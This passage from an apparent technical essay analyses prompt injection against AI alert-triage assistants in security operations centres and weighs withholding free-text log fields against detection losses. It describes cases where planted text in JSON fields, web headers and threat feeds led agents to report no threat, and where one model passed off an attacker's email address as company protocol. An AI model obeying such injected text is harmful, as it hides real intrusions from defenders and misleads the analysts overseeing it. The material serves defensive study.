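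Values in a structured format can still be free text. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) tested an agent that investigates hacked computers and receives its results as JSON, a format that separates named values with brackets and quotation marks. He hid an instruction in the settings of a scheduled task, along with characters that imitated the end of the data. A JSON parser can distinguish these characters from real brackets, but a language model reads them all as text.

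Nakajima ran 800 trials on four models from 2025, with a hidden instruction to report no threat. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how the analyst worded the request. When the analyst required the answer in a fixed form, the attack never worked on three models and worked 12% of the time on the fourth. The form of the answer therefore gave much more protection than the form of the input. Nakajima summarizes the result as about 0% for all models, which understates the rate for the fourth.

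### Sorting the fields

A SOC can sort its fields by which check, if any, makes them safe to pass to the model. Some are safe after a type check, because no value of the right type can hold a sentence. Others are safe only if software finds the value in the defender's inventory, such as a list of accounts or machines. The rest are never safe to pass on, because their legitimate values are too varied to list.

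The table applies this to 16 fields from Elastic's schema. "Wildcard" and "match_only_text" are further kinds of string.

| Field | Elastic's type | Group | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (@timestamp) | date | Type check | The time in one fixed format |
| Source address (client.ip) | ip | Type check | The address |
| Source port (client.port) | long | Type check | A whole number from 0 to 65,535 |
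| Signature valid (code_signature.valid) | boolean | Type check | True or false |
| Outcome (event.outcome) | keyword | Type check | "Success", "failure" or "unknown" |
| Country code (client.geo.country_iso_code) | keyword | Type check | A code from the official list |
| Rule number (rule.id) | keyword | Inventory | The number of one of the SOC's own rules |
| Username (client.user.name) | keyword | Inventory | An internal account number, or "no such account" |
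| Hostname (client.domain) | keyword | Inventory | An asset number, or "unknown machine" |
| Page requested (url.path) | wildcard | Inventory | A page on the site's list, or "no such page" |
| Domain looked up (dns.question.name) | keyword | Inventory | A domain on the SOC's list, or "not listed" |
| URL query (url.query) | keyword | Never safe | Nothing |
| User agent (user_agent.original) | keyword | Never safe | Nothing |
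| Command line (process.command_line) | wildcard | Never safe | Nothing |
| Log message (message) | match_only_text | Never safe | Nothing |
| Whole original record (event.original) | keyword | Never safe | Nothing |

"Nothing" here refers to the field's own text, from which code can still compute features.

Splitting a free-text field into parts doesn't necessarily move it into a safer group. Elastic's *URL fields* splits a web address into a dozen or so parts, and only the port is a number. Elastic's *User agent fields* lists a browser name and version, both keywords that software extracts from the user agent. They are safe if the software picks them from its own list of browsers rather than copying them from the text.

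The software should also write out a new copy of the value instead of passing on the text it checked. An IPv6 address, the newer and longer kind of IP address, can end in a percent sign and a label for the network connection. Python's standard address parser accepts almost any text as that label, so an attacker could add a sentence to a genuine address and it would still pass the check. Converting the address to a number and back, without the label, removes the sentence.

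Inventory checks must require an exact match. Neaves's Windows username began with "Administrator" and his SSH username began with "root", so software that checked only the start of the name would have accepted both. The inventory must also be closed to additions by outsiders. If customers choose their own usernames when they register on a website, an attacker can register one that contains an instruction, and it will then match the list of accounts exactly. Many networks likewise add each new machine under whatever name it reports. In the table, the model therefore receives account and asset numbers, which the defender assigns.

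For the payroll alert, these checks confirm that the eight structured fields contain no attacker's text, provided the asset name comes from the company's own inventory. If the software took the name from the request instead, the attacker could have written it.

### How free text gets back in

A SOC can classify every field correctly and still give the model an attacker's words, because software copies text between fields. Elastic's *Event fields* describes a field that holds the entire raw record, alongside the fields that the SIEM extracted from it. Analysts can't search this field by default, so they may forget it exists, but a tool that fetches whole records will return it. Elastic's schema also lets software build a message for a log that lacks one by joining other fields, which may include the username from a login attempt.

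Alert titles can also contain attackers' text. Elastic's *Rule fields* lists a rule's name and description as keywords. The defender normally writes these, but an engineer may set up a title that quotes a value from the event, such as "Failed login for" followed by the username, to save analysts a click. This lets the attacker write part of the title. Passing on only the rule's number avoids this, since the software can look up the fixed part of the title in the SOC's own list.

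A clean field can also lead the software to fetch text from outside. SIEMs often add information to an alert by looking up its source address. The lookup may return a hostname, which is usually controlled by whoever controls that range of addresses. It may also return a threat-intelligence entry, a record of what others know about a suspicious address. In a copy of Elastic's schema hosted by Rust Digger, the name and description of a threat-intelligence feed are plain strings. The example feed is the AlienVault Open Threat Exchange, to which the public can contribute.

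Nakajima used this route in another demonstration, putting an instruction in the headers that a web server sends with its replies. The agent was investigating suspicious connections and read the instruction when it looked up more information about them. The agent then reported no threat. The attack would have worked even if the original record had contained only checked addresses and ports.

Case notes can also repeat an attacker's words, as the earlier analyst's note did in the payroll alert. Summaries written by another model can too, and they are harder to trace. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, the planted text was meant to put an attacker's email address in the summary. One model told the analyst to report the problem to that address and said this was the SOC's own protocol. If software saved that summary in a ticket, the next assistant would see the attacker's address presented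 as company policy. Something similar happened in one of Tenet's demonstrations, where a coding agent trusted a false repair because Sentry's own AI had adopted it.

Neaves recommends finding such routes with an old method from software security, drawing a diagram of every source of data, every place the data ends up and the paths between them. For a triage assistant, the diagram has to include lookups, notes and other models as well as the log.

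### Deception without instructions

An injected instruction works because the model follows it, while deception relies on misleading evidence that might lead a careful human to the same wrong conclusion. A forged approval in a user agent is often closer to deception than to instruction. Withholding free text stops the forged approval, which consists of words, but doesn't stop deception that uses the structured fields.

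An attacker can't use a checked IP address to tell the model to close an alert, but still chooses where to connect from. In the payroll example, the probe arrived at 02:14 from an outside address. The attacker could instead rent a server in the company's home city and send the probe on a weekday afternoon. Every field would be accurate, and the alert would look less suspicious to an assistant that treats odd hours and distant addresses as warning signs.

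An attacker who has taken over a machine can falsify its logs. Elastic's *ECS categorization field* defines an event's outcome from the perspective of whatever produced the event, so a hijacked server could record a successful login as a "failure", and that value would pass the type check.

Some services also accept events from strangers. Tenet found more than 2,700 keys for Datadog's monitoring service exposed on the internet, and showed that an attacker with such a key could plant a fake urgent alert. Withholding the alert's text would keep the assistant from reading the command Tenet put there, but the SOC would still have an alert about something that never happened.

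Flooding doesn't require false data. The attacker can send thousands of real but harmless probes from many addresses, each matching rule 40112, and hide the serious one among them. If the serious probe differs from the others only in its URL, an assistant that can't see the URL can't pick it out.

Supporters of withholding can reply that attackers were choosing convenient addresses, forging records and flooding analysts with alerts long before language models, when SOCs used only fixed rules and human judgement. Withholding is meant to remove a new weakness, in which attackers use text in a log to take control of the software that reads it, and it would be unfair to reject it for leaving the older problems in place. SOCs also have established remedies for those problems. They can accept logs only from machines that prove their identity, group repeated alerts, and compare records from separate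 systems. An intruder who falsifies a server's log usually can't change the firewall's record of the same connection.

The reply is right about what withholding is for, but an assistant changes how well the old tricks work. Flooding is less effective against an assistant than against people because it doesn't get tired. An assistant is also more uniform than a team of analysts, so if one combination of address, hour and port leads it to dismiss a real attack, the same combination will probably work again tomorrow, and at other companies that use the same product. To look for such combinations before an attacker does, a SOC can replay known attacks with a different source country or time of day and check whether the verdict changes.

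## What triage loses when free text is withheld

Withholding free text leaves the assistant with less evidence about every alert, including those that contain no injection. The loss varies with the type of alert, because some attacks show up in counts, times and addresses, while others differ from ordinary work only in their wording.

### Four types of alert

| Alert | What structured fields can settle | What needs the wording |
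|---|---|---|
| Web attack | Whether the server refused the request, how many pages the sender tried and how quickly | Whether the rule matched a real attack, and what the attacker was after |
| Phishing email | Whether the sending server may use that domain, how old the domain is, how many employees received the email | What the email asks the reader to do |
| Suspicious command line | Which program ran, under which account and when, and whether its signature is valid | What the user told the program to do |
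| Impossible-travel login | Whether anyone could have covered the distance in the time, and whether the device is familiar | Whether the employee has explained the trip in a message or ticket |

In the payroll alert, the status code shows that the server refused the request, so an analyst doesn't need the URL to know that the attempt failed. Scanning also leaves a pattern in the structured fields, because someone looking for hidden pages requests many that don't exist. Free text can even mislead an investigation. In a second test scenario, the system built by Tsegai and colleagues missed one attack out of 20 because it searched for an exact URL path that appeared only once in the scan, so it found only the original alert. A search for the sender's address would probably have found the rest of the scan. But the assistant needs the URL to check whether rule 40112 matched a real attack.

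Detecting phishing depends much more on wording. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of emails for research and lists six sources of clues: the body, links, attachments, headers, page layout and the reputation of outside domains. Code can reduce many of these to numbers or yes-or-no answers, such as how many subdomains a link has. However, attackers can forge headers, and *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that they can also get past detectors that rely on links alone. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and asks the finance team to pay future invoices into a new bank account, the email may have genuine headers, no link and no attachment. Only the body would then reveal the fraud.

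Command lines are difficult to withhold because attackers often use programs that come with the computer, such as PowerShell, a Windows tool for administrators. The program's name, hash and signature are then the same in an attack as in routine maintenance. Code that checks the command line for keywords can't reliably distinguish the two either. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) points out that harmless administrative scripts can contain the same suspicious strings as malicious ones, including commands that download files or decode hidden text.

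*SENTINEL* (2026) suggests that the exact characters in a command matter. Its detector's accuracy on disguised commands and commands linked to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group, fell from 91.6% to 86.0% without the component that reads them character by character. The rest of the detector still processed the commands, so withholding them entirely would probably reduce accuracy much more. Context also helps. *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* (2024) notes that a command can look harmless until someone reads it with the same user's previous commands. *SCADE* (2024) adds metadata to help distinguish unusual use from normal use. Both add context to the command text rather than replacing it.

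An impossible-travel alert fires when one account logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. If an employee logs in from Madrid at 09:00 and Singapore at 10:00, code can calculate that the trip was impossible. The usual innocent explanation is a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, and software can check the address against the company's list of VPN servers. In the simulated company in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the only detector that found impossible travel worked from the order of each account's events, but it raised about 14,000 false alarms a day across all types of attack.

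In one of Tsegai and colleagues' examples, the models resolved a login alert without any free text, using counts, times, addresses and login results. The first model flagged a possible attack because one account had logged in to its mailbox seven times in three minutes. A second model disagreed because there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the company. A third correctly dismissed the alert.

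Even the full text isn't always enough to classify an alert. Three of the 225 attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' main benchmark came from log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and process number. Only the surrounding activity could distinguish them, and the researchers' system missed all three.

### What the Oslo study measured

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tests how much better language models judge alerts when they can gather evidence. The researchers used web-server logs from two half-hour periods in a public dataset. In one period, an attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to gain access, while the other contained no known attack. Each model had to judge an invented alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour".

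In the baseline test, the model received the alert and a summary of the network logs. The summary gave the number of events and alerts, the most frequent rule numbers, and the busiest source and destination addresses.

In the full workflow, the model chose up to four prepared queries. It could add one database query of its own and had to choose keywords for a search of other logs, such as login records. Software ran these searches and limited how much they returned. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third either gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or triggered one more round of evidence gathering. Eilertsen and colleagues ran every test 100 times on each of four small models.

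| Model | Attack called malicious: summary only | Attack called malicious: full workflow | Attack called benign: summary only | Attack called benign: full workflow | Harmless period called benign: full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 1% | 0% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 4% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 35% | 3% | 85% |

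Detection rose from 0% to an average of 93%. The paper's text says all the baseline models classified the attack as benign, but its figures show that only Gemma always did. Claude and GPT-5-mini almost always answered "uncertain", and a SOC would normally send those alerts to a human. If only benign verdicts count as missed attacks, the average miss rate fell from 34% to just under 2%.

GPT-5-mini found the attack every time but called the harmless period uncertain every time. It could help a SOC decide which alerts to read first, but it wouldn't close any false alarms.

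The results show that models need evidence, but they don't show how much of it has to be free text. The baseline models received only the summary, without the login records. The full workflow added structured results, free text such as page addresses and raw log lines, and extra reasoning steps, all at once. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* nevertheless describes the same models receiving the same data, and attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the models.

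The decisive evidence in the paper's example was a count of 286 failed logins to one account from one address. The workflow found these through its keyword search, which returned raw text. Ordinary code could have counted the failures, matched the username to an internal account number and passed only those numbers to the assistant. An assistant without free text might have caught this attack too, although Eilertsen and colleagues didn't test that.

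Repeated evidence gathering doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. On the attack logs, GPT-5-mini and Qwen never used a second round, and they still detected the attack in 100% and 95% of runs.

The 93% also comes from a single attack. Each model judged the same half hour 100 times, so the figure measures how consistently the models recognised that attack. They might do much worse on others. To isolate the value of free text, researchers would need to run the workflow on many attacks, then repeat it with counts and checked values in place of the page addresses, messages and log lines.

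### Tests that remove some of the evidence

No published test appears to remove the free text from security alerts while leaving everything else unchanged. The closest tests remove other information or use structured data without a full-text comparison.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) tested two models on 23,100 emails. Each model classified the emails once from the subject and body alone, and once with the sender, links and attachment names as well. The extra fields reduced the number of phishing emails classified as valid from 33 to 13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1,190 to 882 for Qwen 2.5 72B. They also reduced the number of valid emails that Gemini flagged as phishing from 398 to 215. But both models got worse at recognising spam with the extra fields, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

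Gemini did well with little more than the body, which supports the view that phishing triage needs the wording. But Toth and colleagues never removed the body, so they didn't test how much worse triage gets without it. Their test probably also exaggerates the value of the extra fields. A language model wrote most of the emails and filled in many of the missing links, following rules that required deceptive or invented domains for phishing but allowed real company domains for valid emails. The links therefore contained a clue that real emails may lack. Sender names, links and attachment names are also free text that an attacker can write, so withholding free text would remove most of them too.

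Canale removed structured context instead. His triage model normally received facts about each person, device and service, such as an employee's role, working hours and on-call status. Without these facts, the share of attacks that reached analysts fell from 30% to 21% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, or about seven fewer attacks out of 73, while false alarms stayed the same. The defender supplies this context, so a SOC that withholds free text could add more of it to make up for part of the loss.

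Canale also removed whole groups of logs, before any language model was involved. Without the logs of running programs and network activity, one detection method found 28% of attacks instead of 72%. Removing performance and tracing data, which made up 14% of events, had no measurable effect. These tests removed structured fields and free text together, but they show that useful evidence can be spread unevenly across logs. A SOC should therefore measure the effect of each field separately.

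Another of his tests shows how code can recover information from content that the assistant doesn't read. At first, the fact that a program had never run at the company was a useful warning sign. But when employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, detection of new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. A separate classifier that examined the files found 95% of the malicious programs, but it produced between 57 and 539 false alarms a day when the harmless programs were built with unfamiliar tools.

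*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to triage from structured data. The researchers' software reduces alerts to fields such as addresses, ports, protocols, processes, file hashes and network behaviour. Models trained on these reduced alerts rated the risk correctly 94.2% of the time. This suggests that a small set of fields can support accurate triage. But the process and behaviour fields may contain free text, and the researchers don't report a comparison with the original alerts.

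For comparison, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models that could inspect recorded network traffic. On one dataset, GPT-5 recognised 96% of attacks and every false alarm, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised every attack and 92% of false alarms. On a second dataset, Claude recognised four of five attacks, but five attacks are too few to estimate a rate. These figures suggest how well good models can triage alerts when they have plenty of evidence.

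### Analysts' time

Withholding free text can take up analysts' time. The assistant may send them more alerts because it can't rule out an attack, and each alert may take longer to review because the summary leaves out what the URL or email contained. Showing the original text beside the summary would shorten each review, but the analyst would still have to read the text.

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts using an assistant that could read the emails also found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as analysts without it. Part of the gain came from starting with the emails that the assistant had labelled malicious. An assistant that couldn't read the body would probably sort the emails less accurately and save less time, but the trial didn't include one.

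Canale simulated the choice between fast automation and human review. When people reviewed every alert, they made 76 reviews a day and contained 32 attacks, with a median containment time of 28.7 minutes. When the model could close alerts and isolate machines on its own, people made only six reviews a day and the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the system contained only 17 attacks. The review times were drawn from an assumed distribution, not measured from analysts at work. Even so, the simulation shows why a SOC can't judge an assistant only by the hours it saves.

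### When withholding misses fewer attacks

A SOC can compare the two designs with four numbers. Let t₁ be the share of attacks that the assistant detects when it reads free text without injections, and t₀ the share it detects when the software withholds free text. Let q be the share of attacks that carry an injection. Let s be the injection's success rate, meaning the share of otherwise detectable attacks that it hides.

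With full text, the assistant detects

t₁ × (1 − q × s)

of all attacks. If withholding blocks every injection, the assistant detects t₀ whatever the values of q and s. Withholding therefore misses fewer attacks when

q × s > 1 − t₀/t₁.

This is the earlier comparison between withholding and full text, rewritten in terms of detection. For an invented example, let t₁ be 0.93 and t₀ be 0.80. The right-hand side is then

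1 − 0.80/0.93 ≈ 0.14.

Whether to withhold free text depends heavily on how well the assistant resists injection. If injections succeed 68% of the time, as forged authority did against the undefended classifier tested by Pandey and Bhujang, withholding is better when more than 21% of attacks carry an injection. At the 15% success rate they measured with field tagging, withholding is better only when more than 93% of attacks carry one.

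It also depends on how much evidence the remaining fields provide. If better context and code-based checks raised t₀ from 0.80 to 0.85, the two limits would fall to 13% and 57%.

If an attacker always injects (q = 1), withholding free text detects more attempts than showing it whenever s is above 0.14. At s = 0.68, full text would detect only 30% of attempts, compared with 80% for withholding. At s = 0.15, the figures are 79% and 80%. Canale measured rates for Gemini 4 on either side of 0.14, 17% without a limit on what the model could close and 8% with one, though both come from small samples.

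Targeted attacks can matter even if they are rare, because they may do more damage. Suppose one attack in 100 comes from someone who always injects, and missing that attack costs 50 times as much as missing any of the others, none of which carries an injection. If the SOC weights each attack by its cost, q becomes

50/(50 + 99) ≈ 34%.

This is above the 21% limit for the weaker assistant, so withholding free text would reduce total damage even though only 1% of attacks carry an injection. Withholding it would still be the wrong choice for the assistant with an s of 0.15.

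The rule also assumes that a failed injection has no effect, but it can expose an attack. In one of Canale's tests, injected text caused Flash-Lite to close one attack but keep three that it would otherwise have closed. Let g be the share of otherwise missed attacks that an injection exposes. Full text then detects

t₁ × (1 − q × s) + q × (1 − t₁) × g.

If q = 1, s = 0.15 and g = 0.5, this comes to about 83%, so providing full text does better than withholding it. At s = 0.68, the correction is far too small to change the result.

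### Counting the extra alerts

A SOC could satisfy the rule by sending every alert to a human, so it also has to count false alarms. Let B be the number of harmless alerts for each attack. Let f₁ and f₀ be the shares of harmless alerts that the assistant sends to people with and without free text. When withholding catches more attacks, the number of extra reviews for each additional attack detected is

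B × (f₀ − f₁) / (t₀ − t₁ × (1 − q × s)).

Suppose there are 1,000 harmless alerts for each attack, and withholding free text raises the share of these sent to people from 10% to 20%. That adds 100 reviews per attack. The table is based on five minutes per review, the top of the one-to-five-minute range that Zhao and colleagues give as typical for handling an alert. t₁ stays at 0.93 and t₀ at 0.80.

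| Attacks carrying an injection (q) | Success rate (s) | Detected with full text | Detected with text withheld | Extra reviews per additional attack detected | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.68 | 92% | 80% | No additional attacks detected | None worth paying |
| 30% | 0.68 | 74% | 80% | About 1,700 | 140 hours |
| 100% | 0.68 | 30% | 80% | About 200 | 17 hours |
| 100% | 0.15 | 79% | 80% | About 10,500 | 880 hours |

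Spending 17 hours to find another attack might be worthwhile if the assistant is weak and the attacker always injects. If the assistant is resistant, finding another attack takes 880 hours, and the SOC would probably do better to spend that time on something else, such as auditing closed alerts. Both figures grow in proportion to B, and many SOCs have far more than 1,000 harmless alerts for each attack.

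Canale limited what the model could close and compared the attacks recovered with the false alarms added, though only in simulation. With Flash-Lite, the limit returned six attacks to the analysts' queue and added about seven false alarms over a day and a half. His simulated company of 200 people had 73 attacks in that time. In a company with few attacks, the same limit would produce many more false alarms for each attack recovered.

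### Applying the rule to the four alerts

The separate reader offers a third option. In the cautious version described earlier, its fixed-form answers can make a verdict more serious but never less serious. Let r be the share of attacks that this design detects when nobody misleads the reader. If injections mislead it at the same rate s, it detects

t₀ + (r − t₀) × (1 − q × s).

The next table applies this to an attacker who always injects. The values of t₀ and r are invented to reflect how much each type of alert depends on wording. In every row, an assistant that reads the full text detects 93% of attacks without injections. Against this attacker, it detects 79% when s is 0.15 and 30% when s is 0.68.

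| Alert | Text withheld (t₀) | Reader, no injection (r) | Reader, s = 0.15 | Reader, s = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible-travel login | 92% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Web attack | 80% | 91% | 89% | 84% |
| Suspicious command line | 60% | 80% | 77% | 66% |
| Phishing email | 40% | 85% | 78% | 54% |

Withholding free text suits the login alert because it lowers detection by only one percentage point. It misses fewer attacks than providing the full text once about 2% of attacks carry an injection at s = 0.68, or about 7% at s = 0.15. A reader adds almost nothing for this alert, so its extra cost isn't justified.

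When an attacker always includes a prompt injection, the reader catches more web attacks than any other design. When injections are rare, an assistant given the full text catches slightly more, 93% compared with 91% for the reader. Most of the questions the reader needs are easy to prepare.

For command lines and phishing emails, full text works better when the assistant resists injection well. At s = 0.15, it does slightly better than the reader even if every attack carries an injection, and much better if none does. Withholding alone can't beat full text for either type at that s, whatever q is. At s = 0.68, the reader is clearly better against a targeted attacker.

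The cautious reader can't clear false alarms, so a harmless PowerShell script that looks suspicious from its structured fields still goes to a human. A SOC with hundreds of such alerts a day might accept a higher risk of injection to avoid reviewing them all.

The SOC can use different designs for different alert rules, because the rule number is available before the software builds the prompt. For example, the software could give the assistant only structured fields for a login alert, send the payroll alert's URL to a separate reader, and allow full text for a phishing report.
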